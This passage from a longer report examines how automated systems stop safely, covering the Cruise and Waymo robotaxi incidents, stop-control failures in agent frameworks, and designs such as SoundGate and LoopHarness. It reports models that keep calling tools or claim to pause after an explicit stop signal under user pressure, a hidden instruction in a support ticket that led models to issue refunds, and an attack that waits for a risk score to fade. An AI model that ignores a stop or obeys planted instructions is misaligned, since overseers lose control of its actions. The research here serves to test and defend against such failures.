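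The rules give the operator little guidance. According to Kröger and Brettin, EU law allows a fully automated car to leave its minimal risk condition once self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone. ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires a human to interact with the system before the car resumes. In Germany an operator can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes, or suggest another if the car requests one. Switzerland allows only a driver at the scene to move a car that cannot move itself. None of these rules covers how to remove a car whose fault remains, or what to do with one that has lost only part of its capability, such as its backup power.

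Kröger and Brettin explored such cases in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, mapping the possible sequences of events for five causes. The cars could usually stop, but many sequences ended with the car driving again for a while to reduce the risk, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. These findings are based on expert judgement, not measured accident rates. Kröger and Brettin still conclude that a car should perhaps not drive in an area where its only available stop would be unacceptable, even if it can handle the normal traffic there.

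### The Cruise crash: moving too soon

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing a San Francisco intersection next to a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

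Cruise commissioned two investigations, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
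| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and injured her severely. It might have gone as far as 100 feet if her body had not made the wheel slip.

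The robotaxi was designed to stop and then, after some collisions, to move out of the way. According to Cruise, the software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no better place to go, but the software failed to recognise which lane it was in.

The car had other information that should have kept it still. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. It had also tracked her as a pedestrian moments earlier. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the design itself could not cope with the situation. The investigators accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

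The stop lasted a twentieth of a second, too short for anyone to look. The remote staff connected while the car was dragging the woman, and they could see and hear what had happened. Koopman concludes that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help, and should not move until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who may be underneath it. When firefighters arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her. No driving manoeuvre could have produced a safe end state without that rescue.

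Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier stoppages may have influenced the design. Cruise cars had repeatedly blocked San Francisco streets, so the company had a reason to clear the lane quickly. Cruise later updated its software and, in November 2023, recalled 950 vehicles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, the agency said, the company had not disclosed the dragging.

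An AI agent could make the same kind of mistake after an interruption. If it wrongly records a payment as failed, a routine that tries to complete the task will charge the customer a second time. When a second step depends on a diagnosis, that diagnosis needs to be checked first, which takes time.

### The San Francisco power cut: waiting too long

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it should go, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the volume of requests created a backlog.

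Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, which adds up to at least 53 hours. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and workers retrieved the car manually in the rest. However, Waymo notes that the count includes stops caused by congestion and ordinary traffic, and that it is not always certain the car needed help.

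The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled them without notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked faster to park the cars or return them to its depots.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so they answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes for an answer. A stopped car sends no new requests, which slows the growth, but it may hold up other cars and create new problems for the workers. These numbers are illustrative because Waymo has not published its staffing figures.

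SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the commission on behalf of the transport, fire, police and emergency departments, identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire, and a public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold.

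Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not move cars already stuck at junctions. To clear them, the company still needed working communications, staff and somewhere to put the cars. The power cut had also affected Waymo's own facilities, so the company started returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m.

SFMTA regards its counts as too low because city staff were busy with the emergency, and it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. After a public hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, put the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. SFCTA's summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure of 1,593 is a count of stops, and the same car could stop several times. At the hearing,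 Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car, the two figures that would best show whether the fallback was adequate.

Under ISO 23793-1, many of these waits may not have counted as minimal risk manoeuvres. A car that pauses for confirmation can still drive, so the pause may be a temporary stop within normal operation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a system that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, might be better classified as level 3. He also suspects that the driverless car industry has poor methods for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Pictures from that evening show some robotaxis blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived may not have been enough to free them.

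Waymo's fixes mainly reduce the need for cars to get a reply from a remote worker. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, and the company can mark a whole region as having a power cut. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that cars at dark signals then don't need to contact a remote worker, as Waymo's director of product management explained at the hearing. Waymo also told the hearing that it had increased training for its hotline staff and set up a system for ranking urgent problems.

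These changes should help in another power cut, but it is less certain that they would help if mobile networks also failed. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman as saying that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo argued in its January filing that the outage raised no safety issue for the commission to address in that proceeding. CPUC (2026) records that in May, in a separate permit matter, the company added information about rider safety during disruptions after commission staff asked for more detail.

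A fixed waiting time would not have prevented both incidents, because the Cruise car needed to stay still until someone had looked at it, while the Waymo cars needed to leave the junction without waiting for that. There is good reason to doubt a car's picture of the scene after a collision, but much less reason when the car is at a dark signal with working sensors and a known rule for crossing. Approval steps for AI agents raise the same problem. An agent that holds every doubtful payment for a person to check will work well until a bank outage makes thousands of payments doubtful at once.

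### Publicly reported incidents and the case for remote help

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) look for a wider pattern in 11 publicly reported incidents. They sorted the incidents by the part of the driving system that fell short: perception (recognising what is around the car), planning (deciding what to do) and control (carrying it out). Seven of the incidents fall under two headings.

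One entry describes around ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. Another describes several cars in Austin that pulled over during severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. These cars had tried to do what Smith's floor requires, but they stopped in poor places. In 2026, a robotaxi in Austin obstructed an ambulance heading to a mass shooting.

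Tandon and colleagues conclude that a driverless car needs to cooperate with the people who manage the road by recognising a police officer's gestures, following spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb", and using published data on roadworks. They report that one gesture-recognition system identified traffic controllers' signals almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but this was under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. Smoke, darkness or an officer half hidden behind a fire engine could make the task much harder.

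They also propose two kinds of remote help. In *remote assistance*, a person gives advice and the car still decides how to move, as with Waymo's confirmation requests. In *teleoperation*, a person steers and brakes from a distance, using cameras and sometimes a full set of pedals. Remote assistance helps little if the car can't act on the advice. Teleoperation can move a car whose own planning has failed, but it depends much more on a fast and reliable connection.

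The incident list is weak evidence for how often stopping fails. Five of the 11 entries come from a single hearing in the California legislature, and two more rest on documents from San Francisco's authorities, which were in dispute with robotaxi companies at the time. One entry concerns a food delivery robot. In others, the problem was that the vehicle moved, as when a car drove away from police officers. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is inconsistent and that their sample is small. There is also no count of stops that went well, such as when a car halts for a faulty sensor and avoids a crash, and these rarely make the news.

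Short public accounts can also reverse the lesson of an incident. In their discussion, Tandon and colleagues say the pedestrian in the Cruise crash was pinned under the car and that its sudden stop caused more harm. Exponent's timeline shows that the car caused the further harm when it moved again and dragged her along the road. A designer who relied on the shorter account might make cars quicker to move after a collision.

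The examples support the narrower claim that a car can stop as designed and still endanger people who never come into contact with it. They don't show that remote help would solve the problem on a large scale. Waymo already had remote assistance in December 2025, but some cars stayed at the junctions because they didn't get timely replies. Teleoperation would need even more staff in such an event, because one person can safely drive only one car at a time.

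## Software agents: what keeps running after the stop command

A stopped car is at least stationary. An agent's control panel can show "cancelled" while one of its tools is still sending a payment.

Most developers build agents with a *framework*, a software library that supplies the orchestrator, its connections to tools, and stop controls. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six widely used open-source frameworks and found that none of the six reliably prevented external effects.

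### The barrier assumption

Operators tend to assume that a stop works as a barrier, which nothing gets past until someone lifts it. Khan breaks this *barrier assumption* into four requirements:

- While the agent waits for approval, no action that the approval should cover happens.
- A rejected action never happens.
- When the run resumes, no action happens twice.
- Once the framework reports a cancellation or timeout, no further action from that run takes effect.

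An action counts as having happened at its *commit point*, when the tool can no longer take it back. For an email, this is when the tool hands the message over for delivery. A tool may therefore keep computing after a cancellation without breaking the requirements.

The six frameworks don't formally guarantee a barrier, but their wording suggests one. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes its approval control as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which sounds as if the whole run pauses. Khan calls this a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves each framework's maintainers to say whether it is a bug.

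All four requirements are about preventing actions, so a framework could meet them all and still leave a customer's charge unrecorded or wait indefinitely for a manager who has left for the day.

### How the tests worked

Khan wrote a very small workflow for each failure he was testing for. The workflows contain no language model, so a model's choices can't affect the result. Each simulated tool writes to a log at its commit point, and the log shows whether the action came before or after the stop. He defined failure before each test and got the same results in at least three computing environments.

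| Framework and version | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after a cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
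| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no approval before actions | Not tested | Yes, for some tools | Reports the timeout only after the action |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tests like these can show that a failure is possible and how it comes about, but not how often it happens in real use.

### A pause that covers only one branch

Frameworks save time by running several branches of a task at once. Suppose a support agent is about to close a customer's account and send a refund, and the developer has added an approval step before the closure.

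1. The framework starts both branches in the same step.
2. The closure branch reaches the approval step and pauses.
3. The refund branch carries on and sends the money.
4. The framework tells a manager that the run is waiting for a decision.
5. The manager says no, but the refund has already gone.

The manager believes nothing will happen until they decide. Khan calls this failure a *sibling leak* and found it in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. CrewAI asks for feedback only after a tool has run, so it offers no such pause.

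A quicker manager couldn't have prevented the refund, because it goes out before the framework returns control to the program that displays the question. Khan tried pauses from zero to two seconds on LangGraph, and the action went through every time.

He then generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step. All 577 actions running alongside the approval happened during the pause. None of the 363 actions after the approval on the same path did, nor did any of the 331 that LangGraph had scheduled for later steps on other branches.

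An approval step therefore holds an action placed directly after it. A developer could put a separate approval before every consequential action, but LangGraph has had trouble with several approvals pending at once. In one issue, still open in July 2026, answering one of two questions made the whole step run again.

To close the gap itself, a framework can make every branch with an external effect wait for the approval, which loses some of the speed of running the branches in parallel. Otherwise it has to check each action, just before its commit point, against a record of what people have approved.

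### Actions that happen twice

LangGraph saves its progress when it pauses, but on resuming it reruns the interrupted step from the beginning. If that step charges a customer's card and then asks someone to approve the shipment, the approval causes a second charge. The person who approved the shipment believes the run continued from where it stopped.

LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, so a developer who reads it can put the charge in an earlier step. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's avoid the problem by recording completed work. The harm also depends on the service receiving the request. Many payment providers accept an *idempotency key*, a unique label for each intended payment, and ignore a second request with the same key.

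A crash can have a similar effect. Khan reported a fault in which LangGraph may save its overall progress before it saves the results of a finished task. If the program crashes between the two saves, the same task may run again on one machine but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the duplication.

Some engineers recommend a *durable execution engine*, which records each completed action so that a restarted program can read the result instead of repeating the action. Khan tested one called Temporal, and it charged only once, even when he forced it to replay the entire run. The other failures still occurred. But Temporal's documentation doesn't imply that waiting in one branch pauses the others, and it states that cancellation needs the tool's cooperation.

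### Actions that land after a cancellation

Frameworks often run a slow tool on a *worker thread*, a separate line of execution within the same program. When an operator cancels the run, the framework stops waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running. For example, the thread might send a payment just after the framework reports the cancellation. The operator, believing the payment was stopped, might tell the customer so.

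This occurred in all five Python frameworks. In three of them, Khan also tested the same tool written as *asynchronous* code, which regularly hands control back to the main program, and the cancellation worked. An operator cannot see from the control panel which kind of tool is running. In LangGraph.js, a JavaScript framework, even an asynchronous tool completed its action after the cancellation.

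Other systems have similar limits. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several frameworks, including AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, the two predecessors of Microsoft's current framework. After a run is cancelled, AutoGen lets ordinary synchronous tools finish, and Semantic Kernel lets agents process messages they have already received. A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, attempts a cancellation "but success is not guaranteed". It also has no command to cancel every task at once, which matters more when many agents work together.

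### Actions that complete after a timeout

A timeout is more likely to mislead than a cancellation, because people and programs often treat it as a failure. For example, a tool starts a payment, the framework reports a timeout, and then the payment goes through. An operator who believes the payment failed may send it again.

The frameworks differ most here. LlamaIndex prevented the late action. OpenAI's framework also prevented it for asynchronous tools, and it doesn't let developers set a timeout on synchronous ones, which is inconvenient but not misleading. CrewAI kept the calling program waiting past the deadline until the tool had finished, and only then reported the timeout. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program, and the action took place after that limit had passed.

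The variation suggests that the late actions are avoidable. It also means developers can't assume that timeouts work the same way in different frameworks.

### How often would this happen?

A sibling leak can occur only when the agent starts a consequential action alongside another action. Khan gave models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they requested the consequential action in the same turn as a harmless one. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it requested the consequential action, Llama 3.3 70B in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%. DeepSeek V4-flash never did. The task mattered at least as much as the model, and on one clean-up task GPT-4o's rate was 75%.

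He then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause trouble.

| Model | Runs | Runs in which the action happened during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 300 | 0 |

The total is 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%. Whenever a model grouped the actions, the consequential one went through. However, Khan's workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. His results on random workflows suggest that LangGraph would have held the action if the approval had come directly before it. The 18% therefore describes selected tasks in a workflow whose approval step didn't cover the consequential action, and shouldn't be read as the rate for deployed agents.

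The rate appears lower on a public set of customer-service tasks. In 71 turns that included a consequential action, GPT-4o and Claude never requested a harmless lookup alongside it, although GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 such turns. When a task clearly called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also encourage the pattern. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund together with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 7 for Claude and none for Gemini.

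Khan also found 13 public reports of stop-control failures, filed by users or maintainers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern work repeated after a resume, and two concern cancellations that didn't stop the work. The other five involve several approvals at once, but nobody who filed them reported an action going through while someone was deciding. Such cases may be rare, or the people affected may not have noticed.

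### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is a separate program called SoundGate. Every tool with an external effect must ask it for permission immediately before acting. Each request carries a label for the run and a label for the action, and SoundGate checks them in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the duplicate.
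3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

A leftover worker thread can still try to send its payment after a cancellation, but the first check blocks it. In the repeat of the four-model experiment, no action got through in 1,200 runs. SoundGate also blocked every failure Khan had found in the six frameworks, without changes to their code.

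SoundGate adds little delay. A request takes about 53 microseconds when SoundGate keeps its records in memory, and roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds when it writes each decision to disk so that the record survives a crash. In 20 customer-service episodes lasting about 40 seconds each, it released every legitimate action and added about a millisecond per action. The connecting code for each Python framework is 22 lines long. Finding every tool that needs it in a company's existing software takes more work.

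SoundGate controls only tools that send it a request before acting. If a developer forgets to add that request to a tool, the tool bypasses SoundGate. On Linux, operators can block a tool's network access to everything except SoundGate, so that such a tool fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. Tools that act by writing to shared files need separate restrictions.

SoundGate also cannot recall an action it has released. If the operator cancels while a payment provider is processing an approved charge, the charge may still go through, and someone then has to find out whether it did. Actions with several stages cause a similar problem. A hotel booking may first reserve money on a card and collect it later. Rejecting the collection leaves the money reserved.

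When SoundGate is unavailable, no action proceeds. This suits refunds and emails, but it would be dangerous for an agent that has to keep a cold store running. Automated testing and formal checks also found two faults in SoundGate's logic, one of which could have released the same action twice. Khan fixed both, but he also designed the tests, so an independent trial would be valuable.

### When the model ignores the stop

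All of these failures can happen even when the model follows the stop command. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* instead tests whether the model decides to stop while its tools keep working. Its 67 interruption scenarios put an agent in the middle of a job, such as irrigating fields or moving goods in a warehouse, and then give it an explicit signal to stop, pause or wait for review.

A second model plays a user who presses the agent to continue. The user may point out that the job is almost finished, or ask the agent to clear the queue first, but may not pretend that anyone has withdrawn the stop. The exchange lasts up to four turns, and all the tools are simulated.

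After the signal, the agent may pause its work, report the status and ask permission to resume. It fails if it publishes results, restarts without permission, or says it has paused but keeps calling tools. A judging model reads the whole record, including tool calls, and labels the run safe or unsafe.

Each of the 12 models ran every scenario twice, once with a prompt saying it was trusted to work independently and once with a warning about its limits. With Llama-4-Maverick as the judge, the average failure rate was about 12%. Llama-3.3-70B accounted for most of that, failing in 91% of its runs. Doubao-Seed-1.6 failed in about 25%, and DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini failed in 7% to 10%. The other seven models failed in less than 3%, and three of them, GLM-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had no failures.

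The exact percentages may be unreliable. Llama-4-Maverick was one of three extra judges that *ForesightSafety-SAGE* used to check its main judge, GPT-5.4. In a neighbouring category, Llama-4-Maverick judged that agents failed to act on corrections in about 85% of runs, while GPT-5.4 placed that category among the less frequent failures. But both judges rated ignoring a stop as one of the less common problems. People who reviewed 160 runs across all categories agreed with GPT-5.4 in 78% of their individual judgements, and with one another about as often.

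*ForesightSafety-SAGE* also examined four interruption failures in detail. In all four, the agent's first unsafe action came in the third or fourth turn, after repeated pressure. A test that sent one stop message and checked the next reply would have missed them. The suggested safeguard is an "interrupt latch", a control outside the model that disables the tools for continuing the job until an authorised person clears it. SoundGate's refusal of cancelled runs works similarly.

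An investigator can tell a model failure from a framework failure by comparing the time of the request with the time of the stop. If the model requested a payment before the stop and the payment went through afterwards, the framework let it through. If the model requested the payment after receiving the stop signal, the model failed, and so did any stop control that was supposed to block the request. A company needs to record both times, because its payment provider's records show only when the payment arrived.

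Better models would solve only part of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no failures in the interruption scenarios, but in Khan's tests 26 of its runs produced an action during an approval pause. In those runs, the model had requested the action before the pause began, so it hadn't disobeyed anyone.

### Short of a controlled state

An agent's controlled state requires three things: no new external effects, essential work kept running and a known time limit. The built-in controls that Khan tested provide only the first, and only in favourable cases, such as a workflow that takes one action at a time and requires approval directly before each consequential one. The result of cancellation depends on how the developer wrote each tool.

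A gate such as SoundGate can prevent new effects much more reliably, but it cannot identify which actions must continue. In the subscription example, it would block the agent from entering customer 212's charge in the company's accounts, because that entry belongs to a cancelled run. It would also block a refund from that run. Anyone repairing this would have to start a new run with its own permission to act.

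The stop controls also don't show the time limit. A framework can store a paused run for weeks, even though the accounts close on Friday. An operator who sees "cancelled" should therefore wait for any tool call still in progress to finish, then check with the payment provider what went through.

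## Holding a system after a stop: reduced permissions and simpler controllers

Holding a system steady often takes continued action, such as cooling a cold store or keeping a drone in the air, so the first tier cannot simply block every action. It needs something that can still act and that people have more reason to trust than whatever just failed. In robotics this is usually a second, simpler controller, while most designs for software agents keep the same agent and remove some of its permissions. Either way, a designer has to decide what triggers the change, what the system may still do, and who can lift the restriction.

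### Recovery sets

Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, describe a common arrangement in which an unverified advanced controller runs the system and control can switch to a backup controller to keep it safe. The switch helps only if the backup can handle the situation when it takes over. For example, a backup that drops a drone to the ground is safe over a field but dangerous over a busy road.

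Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, define the situations that a backup can cope with as a *recovery set*. This is a group of safe states from which a simple rule, using only the measurements that still work, keeps the system inside the group indefinitely. In symbols, a set X_R of safe states is a recovery set if:

f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every x in X_R and every w in W

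Here x is the current state, and g(x) is the part the system can still measure after the failure. The recovery policy π_R turns that measurement into an action. W contains every disturbance the designer allows for, such as gusts of wind up to a certain strength, and f gives the next state.

Take a warehouse robot driving towards a wall with a failed camera. Its recovery policy is simply to brake, which needs no camera at all. Worn brakes may slow it by as little as 0.8 metres per second every second, so from speed v it needs up to v² / 1.6 metres to stop. The recovery set contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves at least that much room. If the robot starts 3 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, the worst case looks like this:

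| Time since braking began | Speed | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m/s | 3.0 m | 2.5 m |
| 1 s | 1.2 m/s | 1.4 m | 0.9 m |
| 2 s | 0.4 m/s | 0.6 m | 0.1 m |
| 2.5 s | 0 | 0.5 m | 0 |

The robot stays in the recovery set throughout. If it were moving at the same speed but only 2 metres from the wall, the backup could no longer guarantee stopping it before it hit the wall. The main controller therefore has to slow the robot early enough to keep it in the set, even when nothing fails.

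Sinha and colleagues build this requirement into normal operation. At every step, their controller computes one plan for the task and another that reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. Both plans must begin with the same action, so if the camera fails just after that action, the controller can still follow the rest of the second plan.

In a simulation of this approach, a drone had to cross a road. It kept a landing spot on the near side within reach, slowed down, and committed to the crossing only once it could reach a spot on the far side. A version that looked for a landing spot only after losing its vision came down in the road.

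Their safety proof requires a usable backup plan at the start, disturbances within the assumed range, and fallback measurements that stay accurate. It also requires the monitor to raise the alarm before the camera's errors grow too large. The drone simulations assumed a perfect monitor. A real one has to learn from past failures, and for that case Sinha and colleagues prove that the system stays safe with probability at least:

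1 − δ − 1/(n + 1)

The designer chooses the risk δ, and n is the number of recorded failures used to set the alarm. With δ at 5% and 99 failures, the guarantee is 94%. It applies only if the robot uses the same controller and meets the same mix of conditions as in the trials.

Whether a system can stay safe "indefinitely" also depends on what the model includes. In another simulation, the drone's recovery policy was to abandon a landing and keep climbing. The model tracked position, orientation and speed but not battery charge, so climbing counted as safe forever. A real drone doing this would be in a controlled state with a time limit, while the landed drone is much closer to a safe end state. *CESAR* (2023), which describes a method for computing safe control actions, argues that a fallback controller should bring a system to where it can safely stop, not run it indefinitely.

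The operator of the subscription agent described earlier could apply the same idea by letting the agent charge a customer only after a simple backup program has the details needed to record the charge. This would slow every renewal slightly, but if the agent were stopped after making a charge and before recording it, the backup could record it instead.

### Taking permissions away from an agent

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, describe a system called LoopHarness for agents that work through a queue of tasks unattended. It gives the agent one of five levels of privilege and lowers the level as evidence of an attack builds up. After each round of work it updates a risk score:

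new score = max(risk found in this round, γ × old score)

Normally γ is below 1, so old evidence counts for less over time. If the agent's records show that someone has broken a fixed rule, for instance by raising the trust level of a stored note without authorisation, γ becomes 1 permanently and the score can no longer fall. Wu and colleagues call this a *latch*. An authorised deletion, however large, does not raise the score, because otherwise ordinary work would gradually disable the agent.

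The latch is meant to stop an attacker who waits for the score to fade. If γ is 0.7, a sensitive task is blocked while the score is 0.5 or higher, and an attack raises the score to 0.8, the task is still blocked after one quiet round, when the score is 0.56, but goes ahead after two, when it is 0.39. Wu and colleagues ran this attack on 200 simulated tasks. After two quiet rounds, it succeeded in 97% of runs with a fading score and in none with the latch.

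LoopHarness cut the attack success rate to 0.1% across five kinds of attack, compared with 88% to 98% for the alternatives, and the agent still completed 97% of the target tasks when there was no attack. However, each attack targeted a particular component of LoopHarness, and the main results come from one set of models and one run. These results show that the components work as intended, but they are weaker evidence of how LoopHarness would handle unanticipated attacks.

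Wu and colleagues had not built a way for an authorised person to clear the latch. In a separate test of the latch's effect on ordinary work, no run finished all its tasks. They recommend a clearance step that verifies who is asking and restores only specific permissions. However, an attacker who could imitate the operator could use this step to release the agent.

A lower privilege level takes effect only in the following round, so the action that raised the alarm may already have gone through. Wu and colleagues prove a limit on the average number of unauthorised irreversible actions, however long the agent runs:

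B + m − 1 + m/δ

B is the number of suspicious actions that forces a halt, and m is the maximum number of irreversible actions the agent can take in one round. δ is now the lowest chance that a checking model catches a round containing an unauthorised action that the fixed rules missed. With B at 5, m at 3 and δ at 0.5, the limit is 13. The proof assumes that every irreversible action passes through a single gate and that nobody can reset the count. Even if both assumptions hold, an operator could take over a safely restricted agent that has already made a dozen unauthorised payments.

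In *Managed Autonomy at Runtime*, Ramaswamy and Wang (2026) describe a design that controls permissions through five "execution gears", which include observing, suggesting, planning and executing. Certain events, such as errors, trigger a fallback. For a single agent, they report proofs of safe execution, eventual stabilisation and "fallback completeness", which is meant to cover error states that would otherwise go unhandled. They also prove that the design is equivalent to a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices, in which the gear limits the available actions. For several robots, they claim zero collisions, but only under the assumptions of the proof. None of these results covers a hazard left out of the model, as the battery was in the drone example.

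Ramaswamy and Wang tested the design on a simulated assembly cell with three robot arms, using measured data on how arms lose accuracy. Over 10,000 simulated runs, it detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, which was therefore easy to beat. The result also covers only fault detection, and an arm may still be holding a heavy part over a conveyor after the system detects a fault.

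*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance proposal by three IBM employees, gives restricted modes a larger role. When a monitor detects unsafe or unusual behaviour, the agent drops to read-only or search-only operation. Any tool or data source involved in the incident goes into quarantine until someone validates it. More serious cases lead to a pause, then to isolation from sensitive resources, and finally to a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover.

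Their example is a hospital agent that tries to open the records of patients whom the requesting clinician isn't treating. After that, the agent can no longer make new queries or change data, but it can still summarise charts it has permission to use. A clinician halfway through a consultation therefore keeps some of the help that an immediate halt would remove.

AGENTSAFE has a validation plan with 50 to 100 test scenarios but no results yet. Several of its proposed measures concern speed and reliability, such as stopping an unauthorised access attempt within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. Another, "residual harm severity", comes closer to measuring the effects that remain after a stop.

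### Agents that stop themselves

An agent can also decide to stop on its own. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling agents to quit when unsure makes them safer. They ran 12 models through 144 scenarios in which the user's request was harmless but left out something important. A language model simulated the tools, which included bank accounts, medical records and door locks.

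Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second said the agent could quit whenever it wanted. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm from any available action, or if it needed more information to act safely and no safe action could supply it.

In one illustration, a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Without instructions about quitting, the agent picks the first. When it is told it may quit, it notices the ambiguity but sends the money anyway. It stops and asks which address is right only when it has strict instructions about quitting.

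The strict instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by just 0.03. Permission alone raised safety by 0.17. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Safety, no mention of quitting | Safety, strict instructions | Change in helpfulness | Tasks the agent quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
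| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | −0.13 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.40 | +0.09 | 8% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 on average, and the six open-weight models only about 0.15. GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its helpfulness. Newer models may respond differently, and the scores come from a single judge, Qwen3-32B, which was also one of the models tested.

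The experiment scored safety by the risky tool calls an agent made without asking the user, and did not measure the state in which the agent left things when it quit. An agent that took a website offline with the user's permission and then quit before restoring it could get full marks. In the Bitcoin example, nothing has happened yet when the agent quits, so quitting is enough. The results are good evidence for stopping *before* a risky action but provide little evidence about stopping after one.

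Quitting also relies on the agent's own judgement, so it is a poor first tier when that judgement has failed. It works better as an extra safeguard that makes other stops less frequent.

### Handing infrastructure to fixed rules

When an automated system controls traffic lights or a power grid, someone or something has to keep running them after it stops. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes that cities prepare fixed rules in advance and set out who may switch to them. Any resident could request an override, but the decision would rest with one of three authorities:

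| Who decides | Grounds | Longest hold |
|---|---|---|
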